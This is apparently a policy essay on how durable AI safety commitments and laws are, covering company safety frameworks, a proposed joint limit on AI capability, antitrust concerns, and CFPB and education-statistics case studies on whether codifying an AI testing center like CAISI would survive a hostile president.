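Companies back away from their promises mostly because keeping them starts to hurt the business. A promise to stop at a dangerous threshold is easy to keep while no model is near it, but once a model gets close, stopping could mean losing customers, staff and investment to a competitor. Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring its policy before it reached the higher levels, and OpenAI announced its latest rewrite when a model seemed to have reached the top level. Some of these changes may be improvements, since a company knows more about a danger once it is close,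 but by then it also has more reason to want a lenient rule.

### Promising together

If competition weakens safety promises, companies could try making them jointly. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that the two men suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

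Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its score. The objection is serious because a limit that developers can get around would slow only the honest ones. The proposal was then less than a week old, and the companies had not agreed on a measure or a limit.

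American antitrust law also poses a difficulty, because it bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A deal to hold back better products looks a lot like a deal to restrict output. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to such an agreement.

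Executives' statements in favor of a slowdown are weak evidence of a deal, since executives can share an opinion without agreeing to act on it. But the case could make company lawyers nervous about safety talks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow such talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

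Companies have two ways to reduce the legal risk. Each can announce on its own what it will do if others act responsibly, as Anthropic did in its 2026 policy. This requires no agreement, but no company can be sure what the others will do. Companies can also ask Congress to set the limit, so that respecting it is a matter of obeying the law. OpenAI asked for a federal law in June 2026, in a blueprint that would codify the state safety laws nationally, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A company that already pays for safety measures has an interest in making its competitors pay for them too.

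### Promises and the 2023 order compared

| | The 2023 order | Company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | 15 months | OpenAI's "medium" rule lasted 16 months and Anthropic's general promise to pause lasted 29; the White House commitments have never formally ended |
| Content | Developers had to report training plans, security measures and test results | Some developers promised to withhold a model or pause its development |
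| Enforcement | The government could compel the reports | Mostly the company itself, though state laws cover the separate legal frameworks |

Company promises have lasted longer in name than Biden's executive order, but the gap is much smaller for the most demanding promises. OpenAI's original release rule lasted only about a month longer than the order. The promises that have lasted longest without being loosened are either vague, like parts of the White House commitments, or undemanding, like the testing agreements.

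The companies' promises were stronger in content than Biden's order. Nothing in the order could have made a company stop training a model, but OpenAI stopped some of its training in August 2026 partly because of its own framework. The order was more enforceable within its narrow scope, because companies could not stop reporting to the Commerce Department on the grounds that it had become too expensive.

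Company promises are therefore a poor replacement for binding rules, but they have helped produce such rules. Developers wrote safety frameworks voluntarily before California, New York and Illinois required them, and a company that has already published how it would carry out a duty can't easily tell legislators that the duty is impossible.

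## Does a statute hold when a president does not want to carry it out?

Advocates want Congress to codify CAISI so that no president can abolish it alone. But a president can leave an agency in place and still stop most of its work by firing its staff, holding back its money, leaving its top posts empty, changing its priorities or no longer enforcing its rules. The political scientist Eric Patashnik calls one version of this "smothering", in which a reform stays on the books while later policies destroy its spirit (Kelman 2008, *How to sustain reforms*).

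In 2025 the Trump administration cut back several bodies that Congress had created by statute. Of these, a financial regulator and a statistics office are the most useful comparisons for an AI testing body.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act to police banks and lenders. It funded the bureau through the Federal Reserve to try to keep opponents from cutting off its money in the yearly budget.

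In February 2025 the acting directors of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered its staff to stop work. In one two-week pay period, the bureau paid the equivalent of about 1,447 full-time employees not to work, according to its inspector general's report, *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2026). On 17 April the bureau's leaders sent layoff notices to more than 1,400 of its roughly 1,600 employees.

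A federal judge blocked the layoffs the next day. An appeals panel sided with the administration that August, but the full appeals court threw out the panel's ruling in December and reheard the case. It has not yet decided whether courts may stop an administration from effectively dismantling the bureau, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026). In July 2026 the judge paused the case so that Trump's nominee for director could review a newer layoff plan. The bureau then had about 1,100 employees, down from about 1,750 at the end of Biden's term, Banking Dive reported.

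The courts therefore saved most of the jobs, but much of the work stopped anyway. The bureau completed 200 examinations of financial companies in 2024 and scheduled 64 for 2026. It also carried out 559 rounds of monitoring in 2024 but had not resumed any by January 2026. In the year after the stop-work orders, it opened two investigations and dropped 18 lawsuits. Its new leaders said their predecessors had overreached in most of the lawsuits. Courts find it hard to say when a change of enforcement priorities amounts to abandoning the law, partly because an administration is entitled to set its own.

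The statute's wording mattered. Dodd-Frank specifically requires the bureau to run a consumer complaints unit with a telephone number and a database, and that work resumed within about a month. The act sets no minimum number of examinations or investigations, and those fell sharply. Another clause lets the director "fix the number" of employees. Gradler (2026), the bureau's deputy director, cited it in *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* as authority for the newer plan, which would leave the bureau with 556 employees.

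Congress also weakened the bureau in July 2025 by cutting the maximum it can draw from the Federal Reserve by nearly half. Because the cut was part of a budget bill, it did not need the 60 votes usually required in the Senate.

### The education statistics office

The National Center for Education Statistics is more like CAISI because it measures things and does not regulate. It had 102 employees in January 2025 and three after layoffs that March, according to the American Statistical Association. The layoffs left it without the chief statistician the law requires. Commissioner Peggy Carr's six-year term, meant to keep politics out of the job, ended early. She has since seen evidence that some of the center's recent data is "not what it should be", The EDU Ledger reported. An AI testing center reduced to three people could also produce unreliable results, and misleading safety tests may do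 more harm than having no tests.

The White House also held back money from the center's parent, the Institute of Education Sciences. Congress had approved $768 million for the institute for fiscal 2025, to spend over two years. The White House withheld about $224 million of it for more than a year and released it in May 2026, according to Sawchuk and Lieberman (2026). Five weeks before the spending deadline, the institute still had about $180 million to spend, Lieberman (2026) reported in *Ed. Dept. Risks Letting $180 Million for Research Expire as Deadline Looms*. It met the deadline, though it had lost more than 160 of its 190 staff.

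OMB reportedly justified withholding the money by saying that Congress had not specified how to divide it. Congress responded by listing separate sums for research and statistics in the statement explaining the next year's budget, according to *FY26 Offers Hope for IES and the Science of Reading Hearing* (2026) from FABBS, a federation of scientific societies. OMB was still withholding $465 million of that year's money in September. An explanatory statement is weaker than the text of a law, so Congress might do better to put the sums in the statute.

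Lawsuits have had some effect. In February 2026 a judge let research groups sue the Education Department for halting work that the law requires, because the groups had plausibly lost information they were entitled to (Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Fails to Escape Suit Over Research Cuts* (2026)). By then, after the groups challenged its cuts, the department had reinstated one canceled study and dropped a plan to end researchers' remote access to restricted data, according to Public Citizen. The pending House bill to codify CAISI would keep companies' information secret unless they agreed to publish it, so outsiders would have less to sue over. Requiring a yearly public summary of test results could give outsiders a similar claim without exposing trade secrets.

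CAISI had no statute of its own during these cuts, but it kept its testing agreements and later added three developers. The statistics center had a statute and lost 97% of its staff. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the president's wishes matter more than an agency's legal basis.

### Whom a president can fire

Congress used to shield some agencies by letting the president fire their leaders only for a reason such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The commission writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The majority considered these executive powers, and held that anyone who uses such powers must answer to the president.

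The same day, the Court upheld similar protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history. An AI regulator has no such history, so a president could almost certainly fire, for example, the under secretary proposed in the FRONTIER Act, whatever the act said.

Congress might still be able to protect officials from being fired at a center that only runs voluntary tests. The Supreme Court left open whether every office exercises executive power, and it did not settle the rules for removing lower-ranking officials whom department heads appoint. Congress may therefore find it easiest to protect the officials with the least power over AI companies.

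The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests other ways to limit presidential control, such as requiring a minimum number of commissioners or a supermajority before an agency can act. These rules would make it harder for a president to misuse an AI regulator. But they would not help against a president who wants the regulator to do nothing, since he could fire commissioners and leave their seats empty.

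### What makes a reform last

Outright abolition is fairly rare. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, cite a finding that a federal spending program has about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years, so about 90% of programs last at least ten years. But the figure counts a program as surviving even if it does almost nothing.

Patashnik and Zelizer, a political scientist and a historian, argue that a reform lasts when it changes the politics around it. A reform can do this by giving people benefits they notice quickly. Social Security's supporters feared for the program in its early years, so in 1939 Congress moved the start of pensions from 1942 up to 1940 and made them more generous.

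A law can also be made to last by getting companies to invest in the new system. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, carriers changed their strategies, and those that couldn't compete merged or closed. Congress also abolished the agency that had protected them from competition, which made deregulation very hard to reverse. By contrast, the 1986 tax reform closed loopholes but left lobbyists with the same ways to influence tax bills, and many loopholes returned.

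The research that advocates cite partly supports their bipartisan strategy. Congress is more likely to amend a law later if more members voted against it. But laws tend to keep their original form better if one party controlled Congress and the White House when they passed, the reverse of what Thrower found for executive orders. An AI law passed in 2027 would come from a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, so it would lack this advantage.

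Even a law passed by a large majority may not last. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to expand Medicare, the health program for older Americans. Opponents falsely claimed that all seniors would pay the highest new premium, and Congress repealed the expansion about a year later.

### Who would defend an AI testing body?

The main benefit of an AI testing body is fewer disasters, but voters can't see the ones it prevents. So its defenders would have to come from smaller groups with more at stake.

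Licensed auditors are the most promising defenders of a statute. Patashnik and Zelizer note that a reform with widely spread benefits can survive if it creates income for service providers, who then protect it. A law that makes every large developer hire an auditor would create that income. But auditors would have more reason to defend the requirement than to defend strict audits, which their customers may dislike.

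Developers are less dependable. Many technology companies asked Congress to codify the AI Safety Institute in 2024, and a company whose model causes harm would want to say that the government had tested it. But Wall Street's attitude to Dodd-Frank suggests that developers' support may be limited. Patashnik and Zelizer thought in 2013 that banks wanted to keep a weakened version of the law, with enough oversight to give them cover. Banks had already spent huge sums on compliance, but this did not protect the CFPB's examinations in 2025.

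Hospitals, banks and power companies could become good allies if they used the center's results to decide which models to buy. In education, such users had only partial success. Researchers and a bipartisan group of senators pressed the administration to release the institute's money, according to K-12 Dive, and the administration released some of it, but most of the staff did not come back.

CAISI is not yet in a strong position, because its budget is at most $10 million and few outsiders depend on its reports. The NSA's separate test for hacking ability could also give a president an excuse to close CAISI's program as a duplicate. A statute would protect CAISI better if it gave the center a distinct job that other agencies and companies needed done.

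### When a law lasts too well

Bullock fears the opposite, that Congress will pass a reasonable law in 2026, block new state rules and then fail to act again as AI models outgrow the law. Models can outgrow a law quickly. OpenAI's agents exposed a gap in California's SB 53 within a year of its taking effect.

The CFPB's experience strengthens his argument. Federal duties on AI developers need officials to enforce them, but a company can ask a court to apply a preemption clause even if the federal office is empty. A hostile president could therefore leave the country with no working federal oversight and with states barred from replacing it.

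Lawmakers have several ways to keep a law up to date, and most of them make it less durable:

| Device | How it helps | What it costs in durability |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking power | An agency can update standards without waiting for Congress | An unwilling administration can weaken the rules or never write them |
| Review date | Congress gets a scheduled report on whether the law still works | Very little, but Congress can ignore the report |
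| Sunset clause | The law ends unless Congress renews it | A great deal, because opponents only have to block renewal |
| Federal floor | States can add stronger rules | Little directly, but companies that wanted one national rule have less reason to defend the law |

Bullock puts most weight on rulemaking, which he calls "the good stuff". Rulemaking lets a law adapt, but it depends on officials who want to write rules and have time to. Regulators had missed 61% of the 280 Dodd-Frank rule deadlines that had passed by September 2013, even though Obama supported the law. Congress can reduce this risk by writing a default into the statute that applies until officials replace it. Biden's 2023 order similarly applied the 10^26 threshold until the Commerce Secretary chose another test.

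A sunset clause does not suit an office that advocates want to keep. Congress used one to abolish the old airline regulator. It makes more sense to put an expiry date only on the preemption clause and leave the duties on developers in force. Companies that wanted a single national rule would then have to return to Congress, which could ask for stronger safeguards in exchange.

### Which designs the evidence favors

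The evidence best supports writing specific duties into the law. At the CFPB, the same leaders restarted work that the statute spelled out while letting more loosely defined work shrink. This is fairly good evidence, though it comes from one agency, and a court case was pressing its leaders to perform their statutory duties. For AI, a law could require the center to test every model above a threshold before release and publish a yearly summary, instead of only allowing it to run tests. Regulations could set the testing methods, so that officials can update them as models change.

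The evidence for giving outsiders a right to published information is moderate, since the education lawsuits got past the first stage and the department restored some of its work. The case for a federal floor rests more on logic than on a record of how such laws have fared, but the logic is strong, because state laws provide a backup if federal enforcement stops. Fixed terms and limits on firing officials look much less useful after 2025 and the *Slaughter* decision.

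Independent funding helped the CFPB keep paying its staff, but it did not make the bureau's leaders use their powers. Congress also still cut the limit on that funding with a simple majority.

As a rough guess, if Congress wrote CAISI into law, it would have about a 90% chance of still existing after four years under a hostile president, but less than a 50% chance of still doing most of its testing. Lawsuits might eventually restore the work, but the fight over the CFPB had already lasted 17 months when the judge paused it, and an AI company can release several generations of models in that time. A statute for an AI testing body should therefore also require courts to hear such cases quickly.
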